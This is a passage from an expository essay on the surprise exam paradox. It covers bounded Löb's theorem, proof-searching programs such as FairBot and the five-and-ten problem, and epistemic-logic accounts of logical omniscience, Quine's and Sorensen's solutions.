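We can estimate how large M must be by counting the symbols in the argument that P finds only one answer. A second answer would give a contradiction in PA of about N + q(N) symbols, where q(N) is the number of symbols needed to quote a proof of N symbols. If quotation multiplies lengths by ten, the total is about 11N, so the observer needs a proof of Con(k) for PA, with k about 11N. If such proofs have k³ symbols, as in the earlier illustration, and N is 10¹², the proof has about 1.3 × 10³⁹ symbols. That is far too long for P to find, but still much shorter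 than a simulation of P's search, which has to check about 16 to the power 10¹² strings.

An observer with the same limit as P could also predict a Thursday exam if it had Con(PA) as an extra axiom. Con(k) follows from Con(PA) in about log k symbols, and the rest of the argument is short too. So P can fail to predict the exam either because its search is too short or because it lacks an axiom that most mathematicians would accept.

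Neither observer can predict an exam on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. S still allows an exam on Thursday, and PA can prove this by simulating P's search. If the teacher wants to surprise the first observer on Thursday as well, she can make a new announcement with M in place of N, which puts that observer in P's position.

The comparison also raises a problem for treating unique provability as knowledge, because on that view a longer search can take knowledge away. Suppose there has been no exam by Thursday evening. P can prove from S that the exam is on Friday and can't prove this of any other day, so by Kritchman and Raz's standard it is in a position to know. The observer, which searches longer, has the same proof but can also prove that S rules out Friday. From S and the absence of an exam so far, the observer can therefore prove of every day that the exam is on that day, and so by the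 same standard does not know that it is on Friday.

We can partly defend the standard here. The observer has learnt that the teacher's announcement is false, and may reasonably wonder whether there will be an exam at all. P has no such reason for doubt. But if the observer has separate evidence for the exam, such as a printed timetable, they know on Thursday evening that the exam will be on Friday, however many other days follow from S. To allow for this, we would have to ask which premises the observer still has reason to believe, and we can't find that out by counting the provable days.

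## Programs that act on proofs about their own output

The exam student P only searches for proofs. What P finds on Tuesday evening changes neither the day of the exam nor the search P runs on Wednesday. Other programs can act on the proofs they find. If such a program searches for proofs about its own action, finding one may make the proved statement true. The program R instead does the opposite of what it proves about its output.

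### A program that looks for a proof that it outputs 1

Let V be a program that checks every string of up to N symbols for a PA proof of the sentence "V outputs 1". V outputs 1 if it finds one and 0 otherwise. The puzzle comes from *AI cooperation in practice*, by the pseudonymous forum writer Cousin it.

V is deterministic, so it has only one output, but both 1 and 0 look consistent. If V finds a proof that it outputs 1, it outputs 1, as the proof states. If it finds none, it outputs 0, and there is no proof for that output to contradict.

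V checks every string within its limit, so the failure of one way of constructing a proof doesn't rule out proofs that work in some other way. Many people first guess 0 because V seems to need a proof that it will find a proof, another proof for that, and so on. A reader of *AI cooperation in practice* predicted that this regress would use up the whole search, but it only shows that this one construction fails.

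PA proves that V outputs 1 if and only if "V outputs 1" has a proof of at most N symbols. "V outputs 1" is therefore a bounded version of Henkin's sentence, which PA proves by Löb's theorem. V outputs 1 if a similar theorem holds for bounded proofs and the resulting proof has at most N symbols.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, which we used to refute the exam announcement, provides this. It applies when PA proves that, for all x, A(x) is true if it has a proof of at most f(x) symbols. If the computable function f also grows fast enough, PA proves A(x) for all x above some number K.

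The growth condition requires f(x) to eventually exceed every constant multiple of q(c log x), for every constant c, where q gives the length after quotation. If quotation multiplies lengths by a constant, f(x) need only outgrow every constant multiple of log x, as x, √x and (log x)² all do.

Some condition on f is necessary. If f(x) is a small fraction of log x, a proof of A(x) for a particular number x has to contain the numeral for x, which is already longer than f(x) (leaving aside abbreviations, which can shorten some numerals). PA can therefore show that A(x) has no proof of f(x) symbols, so it proves the premise for any formula A, even x ≠ x. The original condition excludes this case, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) does not, because it requires only that f(x) exceed some positive multiple of log x.

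For the proof, we choose a function g(x) that grows faster than log x but is small enough that quoting a proof of g(x) symbols takes fewer than f(x) symbols. For example, if f(x) = x and quotation multiplies lengths by ten, we can choose g(x) = x/20. In the subscripts below, g is short for g(x).

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula D(x) for which PA proves, for all x, D(x) ↔ (□₉D(x) → A(x)), with the subscript standing for g. In words, D(x) is equivalent to "if D(x) has a proof of at most g(x) symbols, then A(x)".
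2. Suppose that D(x) has such a proof. Joining it to the equivalence gives a proof of the conditional in step 1, with g(x) symbols plus a multiple of log x for writing the numeral.
3. Quoting the proof of D(x) gives a proof that D(x) has a proof of at most g(x) symbols. This takes at most q(g(x)) symbols, or x/2 in the example.
4. Joining the results of steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of A(x). In the example it has 11x/20 symbols plus a multiple of log x, which is less than x when x is large. So A(x) has a proof of at most f(x) symbols.
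5. By the premise of the theorem, A(x) is true. PA can carry out steps 2 to 5 for a variable x, so it proves that for all large x, if D(x) has a proof of at most g(x) symbols, then A(x).
6. That conditional is equivalent to D(x), so PA proves D(x) for all large x. This is a single general proof of some fixed length L.
7. Substituting a particular x gives a proof of D(x) with about 2L + log x symbols. For large x this is less than g(x), and PA can prove that it is.
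8. By steps 5 and 7, PA proves A(x) for all x above some number K.

If L is 10,000, step 7 requires x/20 to be slightly more than 20,000, so K is a little over 400,000. The figure for L is invented, but the calculation shows that K depends on the length of one fixed proof.

Cousin it had earlier given a similar argument in twelve steps, with six different length limits. When asked whether those limits might exceed the search limit, Cousin it gave only the rough answer that it matters how complicated the limits are to compute, not how large they are. The logarithms in Critch's proof make this precise. Critch writes in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people had told him they expected such a result, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. He could not just cite Pudlák, because the programs often refer to the length of the proofs about them.

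For V, let A(N) be "V with search limit N outputs 1" and let f(N) = N. PA proves the premise because V is written to output 1 if it finds a proof of A(N). For every N above the threshold, PA therefore proves A(N), and the length of the proof grows only with log N. Once N is large enough for this proof to fit within the search limit, V finds it and outputs 1. This conclusion doesn't assume that PA is consistent. If N is too small for any proof of A(N), V outputs 0.

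Nobody could run V by checking the strings one at a time. Cousin it guessed that the proof might have a length of 10,000, which would mean trying about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings. Another contributor to *AI cooperation in practice* estimated that a home computer could search up to a length of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe up to about 500. But the argument doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that similar programs finish searching almost immediately if they try the right proof first.

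### A program that accepts any answer

Let W be a program that searches the strings of up to N symbols for a proof of "W outputs j", for any number j. W outputs the number in the first such proof it finds, or 0 if it finds none.

This small change blocks the argument used for V. To apply the bounded theorem to the output 1, PA would have to prove that if "W outputs 1" has a proof of at most N symbols, then W outputs 1. But W might first find a proof of "W outputs 2". Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction of slightly more than 2N symbols, so PA can rule this case out using Con(k) for a k of about that size. However, the theorem requires a single proof that covers every N, and PA has no proof that Con(k) holds for all k.

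An argument that treated 1 and 2 alike couldn't work, because it would let PA prove both that W outputs 1 and that W outputs 2.

This second program was Cousin it's original problem. Cousin it didn't know the answer and suspected that it might depend on how the proof checker works. It does, because the output depends on the order of the search. Suppose W searches all the strings for a proof of "W outputs 1" before it searches for a proof of "W outputs 2", and so on. Any proof of "W outputs 1" within the limit then makes W output 1, so the argument for V applies and W outputs 1 for large N. If W searches for proofs of "W outputs 2" first, it outputs 2.

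The program in Cousin it's written solution tries 1, then 2, then 3. A reader of *AI cooperation in practice* asked why the argument that proves it outputs 1 wouldn't also prove that it outputs 2. The diagonal lemma does provide a corresponding sentence for 2. But finding a proof of "the program outputs 2" makes the program output 2 only if its search for 1 has failed, and PA has no short proof that this search fails.

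If W checks strings in alphabetical order, we can't work out its output from either argument. It might find no proof and output 0. The order of the search can change what W does, whereas for V it affects only the running time.

### FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's instructions before they choose.

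A simple way for programs to cooperate is for each to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but adding a comment to one copy would then make both defect. Critch's FairBot instead searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If the opponent always cooperates, FairBot cooperates once k is large enough to allow the short proof that the opponent cooperates. If the opponent always defects, FairBot also defects, assuming PA is consistent. Let A(k) be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot when both have search limit k". If A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, so A(k) is true. PA can prove this implication for all k from the program's code, so the premise of the bounded theorem holds with f(k) = k. Two FairBots therefore cooperate whenever k is above some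 threshold.

Each program finds the proof in its own search, and the proof relies on what both programs would do if they found it, so neither has to act first.

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this game and reports that all of them got it wrong at first, as did he. They either expected the search to run out or gave an invalid reason for cooperation. In later presentations to about 100 graduate students and faculty, Critch and colleagues found that around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion in small groups. These are anecdotes, not controlled experiments, but they suggest that the regress argument is very tempting.

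The same reasoning can produce a bad outcome. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Although this program cooperates by default and FairBot does not, two copies of it with a large k defect against each other, because a proof that they defect would make them defect. When two copies of either program play each other, the outcome depends on which proof they look for, not on their default action. Critch and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that if FairBot plays against this program, FairBot defects and the other cooperates.

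The opponents can have different search limits. But if one limit is 100 and the other has a million digits, the first program can't write down its opponent's instructions in a proof. Critch therefore allows each program extra symbols for its proofs, depending on the length of its opponent. If this allowance is large enough, any two programs of this kind cooperate once both limits exceed some threshold, even if they are written differently.

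Cousin it proposed a related program that cooperates if it can prove that both players will make the same choice. Two such programs cooperate when their proof search limits are large enough, even if they use different proof systems. Against an opponent that always defects, the program defects, as long as its proof system is consistent. But it cannot find a proof that it will defect, because that proof would show that both players make the same choice, and the program would then cooperate.

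In practice, programmers often use cruder tests. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated if the opponent's text contained a particular string that promised cooperation. He doubts that this makes sense but thinks it can be better than nothing when there is little time for computation. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, t Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces the programs with lists of numerical parameters that both players can see. It derives an exact threshold at which players who gradually adjust their parameters for selfish gain move from defection towards cooperation. The model involves no proof search, so it does not use Löb's theorem.

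### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepts that Critch's theorem may be correct but doubts that it applies to programs we could run. His objection concerns non-standard models of PA, which satisfy all the axioms but also contain "numbers" greater than all the ordinary ones. No axioms in PA's language can exclude these models.

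Stevens argues that the threshold K might be one of these additional numbers. PA would then prove that FairBots cooperate for all k above K, but every search limit we could use would be below K. He concludes that we can't be sure two FairBots will ever cooperate, because we can't guarantee that FairBot works in the standard model.

This would be a serious problem if PA proved only "there is a number K such that FairBots cooperate for all k above K". A consistent theory can prove that a number with some property exists even though no ordinary number has it. For example, PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA) proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, but if PA is consistent, no ordinary number does.

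In Critch's theorem, however, K is fixed outside PA. PA proves a sentence containing the numeral for K, and only ordinary numbers have numerals, since a numeral is a finite string. Critch and colleagues' 2022 statement explicitly requires the threshold to be a natural number. The proof shows how to calculate K from known functions and the length L of a particular finite proof, as in the example where K was about 400,000.

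FairBot checks finite strings, so it doesn't have to work in any model either. If a string of at most k symbols is a proof, FairBot finds it, so Stevens's objection fails. In practice, searching through all strings of 400,000 symbols is impossible, even though 400,000 is an ordinary number. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a FairBot with a cleverer search could cooperate with itself on an ordinary computer, but they list this as an open problem.

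### The five-and-ten problem

FairBot acts on a proof about what another program will do. A program choosing between actions might naturally look for proofs of "if I do this, I get that", but the five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong.

Program E can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and gets the value of the note it takes. It looks for proofs, with at most N symbols, of sentences of the form

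"If E takes the five, it gets x, and if E takes the ten, it gets y."

If E finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seems safe, because E takes the five only if it has a proof that the five is worth more.

Let B be the sentence "if E takes the five, it gets 5, and if E takes the ten, it gets 0". In PA, as with the exam announcement, an implication with a false premise is true, so the second half of B is true if E does not take the ten, even though it seems false.

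| Sentence | If E takes the five | If E takes the ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five gives 5, ten gives 10 | true | true |
| Five gives 5, ten gives 0 (B) | true | false |
| Five gives 0, ten gives 10 | false | true |

Suppose that B has a proof of at most N symbols.

1. E finds a proof that favours the five, so it takes the five.
2. E gets 5, so the first half of B is true.
3. E doesn't take the ten, so the second half of B is true as well.

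This reasoning works in PA for all N, so PA proves that if B has a proof of at most N symbols, B is true. By the bounded theorem, PA proves B for every N above some threshold, and the proof is short enough for E to find. E then takes the five and gets 5 instead of 10.

E has made no mistake in logic, and PA has proved nothing false. The proof that the ten is worth nothing led E not to take it, and B is true only because E didn't take it. PA also proves that E gets a million dollars if it takes the ten, since anything follows from the false premise that E takes the ten.

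Critch and colleagues discuss DIMCID, a program with the same structure. It defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They show that two copies defect against each other for large k. Each copy defects because it finds the proof, and the implication is then true because its premise, that the copy cooperates, is false.

According to the paper's answers, DIMCID and a program that always cooperates will cooperate with each other. This is right only if k is small. For large k, DIMCID can prove that if it cooperates, its opponent defects, even though this opponent never defects. Finding the proof makes DIMCID defect, which makes the implication true, so the bounded theorem applies here too.

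Changing the search rule can avoid the problem in particular cases. Suppose E instead acted on the first payoff comparison it proved, whichever note this favoured. The honest comparison has a short proof, so E might find it first and take the ten. But E's output could then depend on the order of the search, as W's can. In a harder decision, the honest comparison might have a much longer proof, and E might not find it first.

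### Doing whatever one is proved not to do

A common remedy is the chicken rule. Before E compares payoffs, it looks for a proof that it will not take the five, or that it will not take the ten. If it finds one, it immediately does what the proof rules out.

If PA is consistent, this first search finds no proof, for the same reason that R's search finds none. If it did find a proof, a simulation of E's run would contradict it.

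The first search needs a slightly larger limit than the comparison of payoffs. Suppose B has a proof of at most N symbols. PA also has a short proof, from the payoff rules, that if E takes the ten, it gets 10. E can't get both 0 and 10, so together these prove that E doesn't take the ten. If the extra reasoning takes t symbols, the whole proof has at most N + t symbols. A first search with this limit would have found this proof, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

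So B has no proof of at most N symbols. The same argument applies to every other comparison that favours the five, because each gives the wrong payoff for at least one of the notes. E therefore finds no proof that favours the five, and takes the ten.

However, the rule prevents E from predicting its own choice. If E found a proof in its first search that it would take the ten, this would also show that it wouldn't take the five, so E would take the five. Assuming PA is consistent, we can prove that E takes the ten, but E cannot find a proof of this in PA with N + t symbols.

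This is a disadvantage when other programs need to predict E. Suppose a program that uses the chicken rule and has a somewhat larger search limit than FairBot plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against it. If FairBot could prove that this program cooperates, the program could prove that it doesn't defect, and would therefore defect. So if PA is consistent, FairBot finds no such proof and defects. Critch and colleagues describe FairBot as rewarding "legible", or easily verified, cooperation. The chicken rule makes a program's cooperation illegible to any opponent with a smaller search limit.

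The rule also doesn't help E find the true payoffs. In the five-and-ten problem, PA has a short proof of what each note is worth. If the value of the ten depended on a very long calculation, a proof combining B with the true payoff could take far more than N + t symbols, so we could no longer use the first search to show that B has no short proof. Even if B had no short proof, E might find no useful comparison and have to rely on its default action.

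False premises are more dangerous for a program that uses the chicken rule than for the exam student. Suppose E added the exam-eve announcement to its axioms and had a search limit large enough to find the refutation. E could then prove anything, including that it won't take the five. If its first search looked for that proof before any other, the chicken rule would make E take the five without comparing the payoffs. P avoids this because it uses the announcement only as a hypothesis.

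### Limiting which statements a program considers

In a comment on the exam puzzle with a bounded student, Vladimir Nesov suggested a stricter kind of limit. He observed that many problems with misleading proofs arise from a greedy search, in which the program acts on any proof that fits its criterion. Such a program might take an action on the grounds that it is going to take it. He proposed that a reasoner might work only with carefully selected statements. A filter, which he called an epistemic membrane, would determine which statements to admit and when.

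Nesov regards the chicken rule as a way of ignoring claims about the program's current action. He thinks a program might also have to ignore other claims, but says it is less clear how, so his suggestion needs more research before anyone can apply it.

Suppose we filter the premises in the five-and-ten problem so that E may use facts about how the payoffs depend on its action, but none about its own instructions. PA then has no axioms about E's action, just as it has none about the exam day m. E can still prove that taking the ten gives 10. If PA is consistent, E can't prove B, because B is false if E takes the ten, and the permitted premises don't rule out that action.

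The same filter would prevent FairBot from cooperating with itself. The proof that FairBot cooperates depends on a fact about its own instructions, namely that it cooperates if it finds such a proof. A useful filter would have to allow this fact for FairBot but exclude the corresponding fact for E, although both describe what a program does when it finds a certain proof.

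## Logical omniscience and the assumptions behind the student's argument

A real student has to believe the teacher on Sunday, remember the announcement on Monday evening, and expect on Sunday to remember it. Replacing "know" with "prove" hid these requirements, because a student who derives everything from PA never forgets or doubts an axiom. We now return to "know" and state them.

Take a two-day exam, on Monday (m = 1) or Tuesday (m = 2). K₁A means that the student knows A on Sunday evening, and K₂A that he knows A on Monday evening. In the version that Chow works through, the announcement, which we call Q, has three parts:

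- m = 1 or m = 2.
- If m = 1, then ¬K₁(m = 1).
- If m = 2, then K₂(m ≠ 1) and ¬K₂(m = 2).

The third part includes the fact that the student will notice if Monday passes without an exam. Unlike S, Q doesn't refer to its own consequences, so we don't need the diagonal lemma.

### Four assumptions and where the argument uses them

| Assumption | In symbols |
| --- | --- |
| Announcement: the student knows what the teacher said | K₁Q |
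| Retention: he keeps his knowledge | K₁A → K₂A |
| Consequences: he knows what follows from what he knows | Kᵢ(A → B) → (KᵢA → KᵢB), and if ⊢ A, then ⊢ KᵢA |
| Foresight: he knows now what he will know later | K₁A → K₁K₂A |

The argument also needs the principle that whatever the student knows is true, KᵢA → A. It then runs as follows.

1. K₁Q, by the announcement assumption.
2. K₂Q, by retention.
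3. K₂(m = 1 or m = 2), by consequences.
4. Suppose the exam is on Tuesday. Q is true because the student knows it, so K₂(m ≠ 1) and ¬K₂(m = 2).
5. Lines 3 and 4 give K₂(m = 2), by consequences. This contradicts line 4, so m ≠ 2.
6. Lines 3 to 5 amount to a general proof of K₂Q → m ≠ 2. So K₁(K₂Q → m ≠ 2), by consequences.
7. K₁K₂Q, by foresight.
8. K₁(m ≠ 2), from lines 6 and 7 by consequences.
9. K₁(m = 1), from lines 1 and 8 by consequences.
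10. So m = 1, and Q then implies ¬K₁(m = 1), which contradicts line 9.

Retention takes us only to line 5, where someone who knows that the student will remember the announcement can rule out Tuesday. The student needs line 7 to rule it out himself on Sunday. Foresight implies retention, because if he knows on Sunday that he will know Q on Monday evening, then he will know it. The reverse doesn't hold, since he might remember the announcement without having known that he would.

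The rule that the student knows every theorem also applies to the truth principle. On Sunday, in line 6, he relies on the fact that whatever he knows on Monday evening will be true. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) explores a weaker rule, under which some principles hold for the students without their knowing them. Treating the surprise part of the announcement this way would be unsatisfactory, because it would suggest that the students had ignored it. In the paper's preferred solution, the students still know the announcement, but the definition of surprise is changed, following Kritchman and Raz, so that students with inconsistent knowledge can still be surprised.

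### Where omniscience comes from

Jaakko Hintikka's account of knowledge uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A student knows a sentence if it is true in every world he considers possible. For example, on Sunday evening he might consider two worlds possible, one with a Monday exam and one with a Tuesday exam. He then knows that there will be an exam but not when.

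Halpern and Pucella show in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* how this definition makes the student logically omniscient. If A and A → B are true in all the worlds he considers possible, then B is too, so he knows B. Logical truths hold in every world, so he also knows all of them. Under this definition, he knows these things whether or not he has done any reasoning. If he knows the axioms of PA, he also knows, for every day i, whether the program P will find a proof of Day(i), because PA proves or refutes each F(i).

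*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts Robert Stalnaker's objection that if we assume logical omniscience, we can't explain why anyone thinks about facts they already know, as philosophers mostly do.

Omniscience doesn't produce the exam paradox by itself, however. We can show this with an omniscient student for whom the announcement is true:

| Day of the exam | What he considers possible on Sunday evening | What he considers possible on Monday evening |
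| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Monday, Tuesday | Monday |
| Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday | Tuesday, no exam |

Q is true in both rows. A Monday exam surprises him because on Sunday he also considers Tuesday possible. A Tuesday exam surprises him because by Monday evening he considers it possible that there will be no exam. He therefore knows Q on Sunday, and if the exam is on Monday, he still knows Q that evening.

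The student draws every consequence of what he knows, but he can't reach line 7. As far as he knows on Sunday, the exam may be on Tuesday, and in that case he won't know Q on Monday evening. So we can avoid the contradiction by dropping the assumption of foresight, even if the student is a perfect reasoner.

### Students who miss consequences

The simplest way to remove omniscience is to list the sentences that the student knows, without requiring the list to include their consequences. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* calls this solution vacuous. We also use our knowledge to answer questions, and a list doesn't explain how we do this.

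Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a different restriction in 1988. Under it, a student knows a sentence only if it is true in all the worlds he considers possible and he is aware of it. So someone who has never heard of prime numbers knows no theorems about them, even though the theorems are true in every world.

Awareness does little to block the student's argument, because he needs to be aware only of the two days the teacher mentioned. Suppose he is always aware of the sentences "the exam is on Monday" and "the exam is on Tuesday", and knows on Sunday that he will know Q on Monday evening. In a world with a Tuesday exam, he knows on Monday evening that there is an exam and that it wasn't on Monday, so every world he then considers possible has a Tuesday exam. Since he is aware of the sentence saying so, he knows it, which contradicts Q. All the worlds he considers possible on Sunday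 therefore have a Monday exam. He is aware of that sentence too, so he knows it, which again contradicts Q.

Veikko Rantala's impossible worlds can block the argument. On Sunday, the student might consider a "world" in which he knows Q on Monday evening and yet the exam is on Tuesday. Line 5 shows that this can't happen, but a student who hasn't worked through the argument may not notice. He then fails to know m ≠ 2, and line 8 is false. This describes the student's failure, but not how long he could think about a two-day exam without noticing the impossibility.

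Halpern and Pucella show that for any finite list of sentences, there is an awareness model and an impossible-worlds model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. Their theorem allows the agent to consider no logically possible world, and requiring at least one rules out some lists. Even so, we can easily describe a student who reaches line 8 but never line 9. To decide whether such a student is realistic, we have to consider how much work the missing step takes.

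Halpern and Pucella also review algorithmic knowledge, which is closer to the student program P. In this approach, an agent knows a sentence if its algorithm answers "yes" when asked about it. The algorithm is sound if it answers "yes" only to sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible. If N is large and we ask P every evening whether S implies an exam the next day, it correctly answers "yes" every time. But the algorithm isn't sound if we treat these as answers to "Is the exam tomorrow?", because at most one of them can be right.

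### When deduction takes time

Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed step logic, later known as active logic, around 1990. It tracks when a reasoner draws each conclusion. If the student believes A and A → B at step t, he believes B at step t + 1. At any step he can also add new observations, for example that Monday has passed without an exam. Ghari formalises the two-day argument in a related system, timed modal epistemic logic, where inference also takes time.

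Suppose the student makes one inference a minute and starts with Q and the belief that he will know Q on Monday evening. He could reason as follows:

- After one minute: on Monday evening, I shall know that the exam is on Monday or Tuesday.
- After two minutes: if it is on Tuesday, I shall also know that it wasn't on Monday.
- After three minutes: if it is on Tuesday, I shall therefore know that it is on Tuesday.
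- After four minutes: that would contradict the announcement, so it isn't on Tuesday.
- After five minutes: it is on Monday.

If the teacher hands out the exam three minutes after the announcement, it surprises the student because he hasn't had time to rule out either day. If he has all of Sunday evening to work through the argument, his speed makes no difference.

The student's argument also depends on his having time to think. He assumes that on Monday evening he will be able to infer "Tuesday" from "Monday or Tuesday" and "not Monday". If he expects to have no time to think that evening, he can't assume this, and the elimination argument stops. He then can't foresee that he will draw the conclusion, but the inference is so simple that this would require an unusually busy evening.

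After six minutes, the student may notice that Q and his own conclusion contradict each other. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis describe a version of step logic in which a reasoner who notices a direct contradiction drops both sentences, so he doesn't go on to believe everything. By the time of the exam, the student may no longer believe that it is on Monday. He would then be surprised because he had found the contradiction and stopped trusting his conclusion, rather than because he was too slow to find it.

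### A test based on the size of proofs

Every long proof consists of easy steps, so if we assume that the student can take any easy step, we imply that he can complete any proof. Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets, who proposed a test for logical omniscience in a series of papers, therefore argue that the limit on an agent's reasoning has to be quantitative.

A system of epistemic logic passes their test if, whenever it proves a statement of the form "the agent knows F", F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that statement. If certain widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, the standard systems fail, because an agent in them knows some short theorems that have only extremely long proofs.

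A system can avoid logical omniscience if each claim to knowledge includes a reason. In justification logic, t:F means that t is a justification for F, and t records how to derive F. A longer derivation therefore makes both t and the claim t:F longer. Ghari notes that equivalent sentences need not have the same justifications.

The test has to be applied to the exam for n days, because a single proof, such as the one for the two-day exam, has a fixed length and always stays below some polynomial. Each extra day repeats the steps that ruled out Tuesday, with one more K in front. The number of lines therefore grows in proportion to n, and the number of symbols grows no faster than a small power of n. The announcement also gets longer with n, so the derivation easily stays within a polynomial bound. A student who completes it isn't showing the kind of omniscience that Artemov and Kuznets want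 to exclude.

If we allow ten lines for each day, the five-day argument takes fifty lines and a thirty-day one takes three hundred. At a line a minute, the student could write them in fifty minutes and five hours. P's elimination proofs grew much faster because each round had to quote the earlier ones. The student avoids this because the rule "if ⊢ A, then ⊢ KᵢA" lets him go from a proved line to knowledge of that line in one more step.

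People seem to use the same shortcut. A student who has just ruled out Friday assumes he will be able to rule it out again on Thursday, without proving anything about his own future reasoning.

### Can limited reasoning dissolve the puzzle?

Nobody is logically omniscient, but the two-day argument uses the consequences assumption only five times, and each use is easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that the exam has led some philosophers to reject even the principle that we know what we competently deduce from our knowledge. Rejecting that principle is much more drastic than pointing out that students can't do long calculations. A student would have to understand every line of a short proof, accept its premises and still not know its conclusion.

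Limits on reasoning do help when the reasoner can't complete the derivation, as with P when N is small. Halpern and Pucella give the example of an adversary who can't factor a large number. Suppose the teacher writes down a thousand-digit number that is the product of two large primes. She announces that the exam is on Monday if the next-to-last digit of the smaller prime is even and on Tuesday if it is odd, and that the student won't know on Sunday evening which day it is. Her announcement is false for a logically omniscient student, who would know the factors, but it is true for a real student, and he can know that it is true.

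But if she promises instead that the exam will be a surprise on the evening before, whichever day it is, the difficulty of factoring no longer blocks the student's argument. Once Monday has passed without an exam, he can infer that it is on Tuesday without factoring anything. He can therefore rule out Tuesday on Sunday evening, and the elimination argument works as before. No other calculation would help, because a student who knows there will be an exam can infer its date once only one day remains.

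So limited reasoning explains surprises that depend on a hard calculation or too little time, but not the original puzzle. To resolve that puzzle, we have to reject one of the other assumptions.

### Quine: the student does not know the announcement

W. V. Quine rejected the first line in 1953. He considered a judge who tells a prisoner that he will be hanged at noon tomorrow and won't know this in advance. As Sorensen quotes him, Quine distinguished four cases: the prisoner will be hanged and knows it, will be spared and knows it, will be spared and doesn't know it, or will be hanged and doesn't know it. The prisoner knows neither outcome, so only the last two remain, and the last one fulfils the decree. Quine concluded that the prisoner should suspend judgement rather than accuse the judge of contradicting himself.

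For our exam, this means the student always considers it possible that there will be no exam. In the table for the omniscient student, we would add "no exam" to the worlds he considers possible on Sunday. An exam on either day, even the last, then makes Q true, but he doesn't know Q on any evening before the exam.

Shaw complained that relying on an everyday notion of knowing evades the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects instead that the students seem to learn something from the announcement. They also know from the teacher which topics she will cover and how she will grade them. If nobody could know anything about the future, the students wouldn't know about the exam, but such scepticism is out of proportion to the puzzle.

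Robert Binkley gave a more specific reason in 1968 for doubting the announcement from the start. If Monday passed without an exam, the student would have to believe "the exam is on Tuesday, but I don't believe it is" to keep believing the announcement. No consistent person who is aware of his own beliefs can believe that, so the student would stop believing the announcement. Binkley's ideal reasoner foresees this and adopts his later self's opinion on Sunday. But on Sunday the student doesn't know that Monday will pass without an exam, so he needn't defer to a later self who may never exist.

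### Sorensen: a truth that the student cannot know

Sorensen agrees that the student would be unable to know the announcement on the last evening, but thinks he can know it at the beginning of the week. If there is no exam on Monday, Q leaves only one possibility, "the exam is on Tuesday and the student doesn't know it on Monday evening". This may be true, and the teacher's colleagues may know it, but the student can't know it that evening:

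1. Suppose he knows "the exam is on Tuesday and I don't know it".
2. He then knows both halves, so he knows that the exam is on Tuesday.
3. What he knows is true, so by the second half he doesn't know that the exam is on Tuesday. This contradicts line 2.

Sorensen calls such a sentence a blindspot, a consistent proposition that certain people can't know at certain times. The proof uses only the truth principle and the step from knowing "A and B" to knowing A and knowing B, so even a reasoner with very limited logical ability has blindspots.

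The table for the omniscient student fits Sorensen's solution. The student knows Q on Sunday but loses that knowledge if Monday passes without an exam, even though he has forgotten nothing. A teacher can therefore surprise him even on the last day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with Gilbert Harman's point that new evidence can destroy old knowledge. Here the new evidence is the lack of an exam on Monday, which makes the announcement less credible.

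Another example from the same entry shows that people can lose knowledge even when their memory works perfectly. A teacher plans a test for Wednesday or Friday. If it is on Wednesday, then five minutes after class she will give the students a drug that replaces their memory of the test with a false memory of an ordinary lesson. Suppose there is no test on Wednesday. Just after class, the students know that the test will be on Friday. Ten minutes later they still correctly remember an ordinary lesson, but they no longer know this, because they would have the same memory if they had taken the test and the drug.

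Sorensen's account works well if the student's only reason to expect an exam is the teacher's announcement. But suppose a printed timetable guarantees an exam on one of the two days. If there is no exam on Monday, the student knows that evening that it is on Tuesday, so a Tuesday exam makes Q false. Q can therefore be true only if the exam is on Monday. The student can't know Q even on Sunday, because he could then work out that the exam is on Monday. Which part of the announcement he should doubt depends on his evidence for each part.

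Chow describes another version by Sorensen, with a guaranteed exam and no passage of time. Five students, Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric, stand in a line. The teacher shows them four silver stars and one gold star and puts one on each student's back. Each student sees the stars of those earlier in the alphabet, so Art sees none and Eric sees four. The student with the gold star must take the exam, and the teacher announces that this student won't know he has it until they break formation. The students rule out Eric, because he would see four silver stars, then Don, and so on.

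This version of the puzzle doesn't involve memory, so rejecting the retention assumption can't solve the puzzle in general. The foresight assumption becomes that each student knows what the next one knows. We can avoid the contradiction by dropping this assumption in a single case. Suppose Don has the gold star. Art, Bob and Carl can all know the announcement and rule out Eric. Don sees three silver stars, so if he also knew the announcement, he would rule out Eric and know that the gold star was his, which would make the announcement false. Don therefore can't know the announcement, although the other three can and he sees more stars than they do.

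### Dietzfelbinger: five unjustified steps

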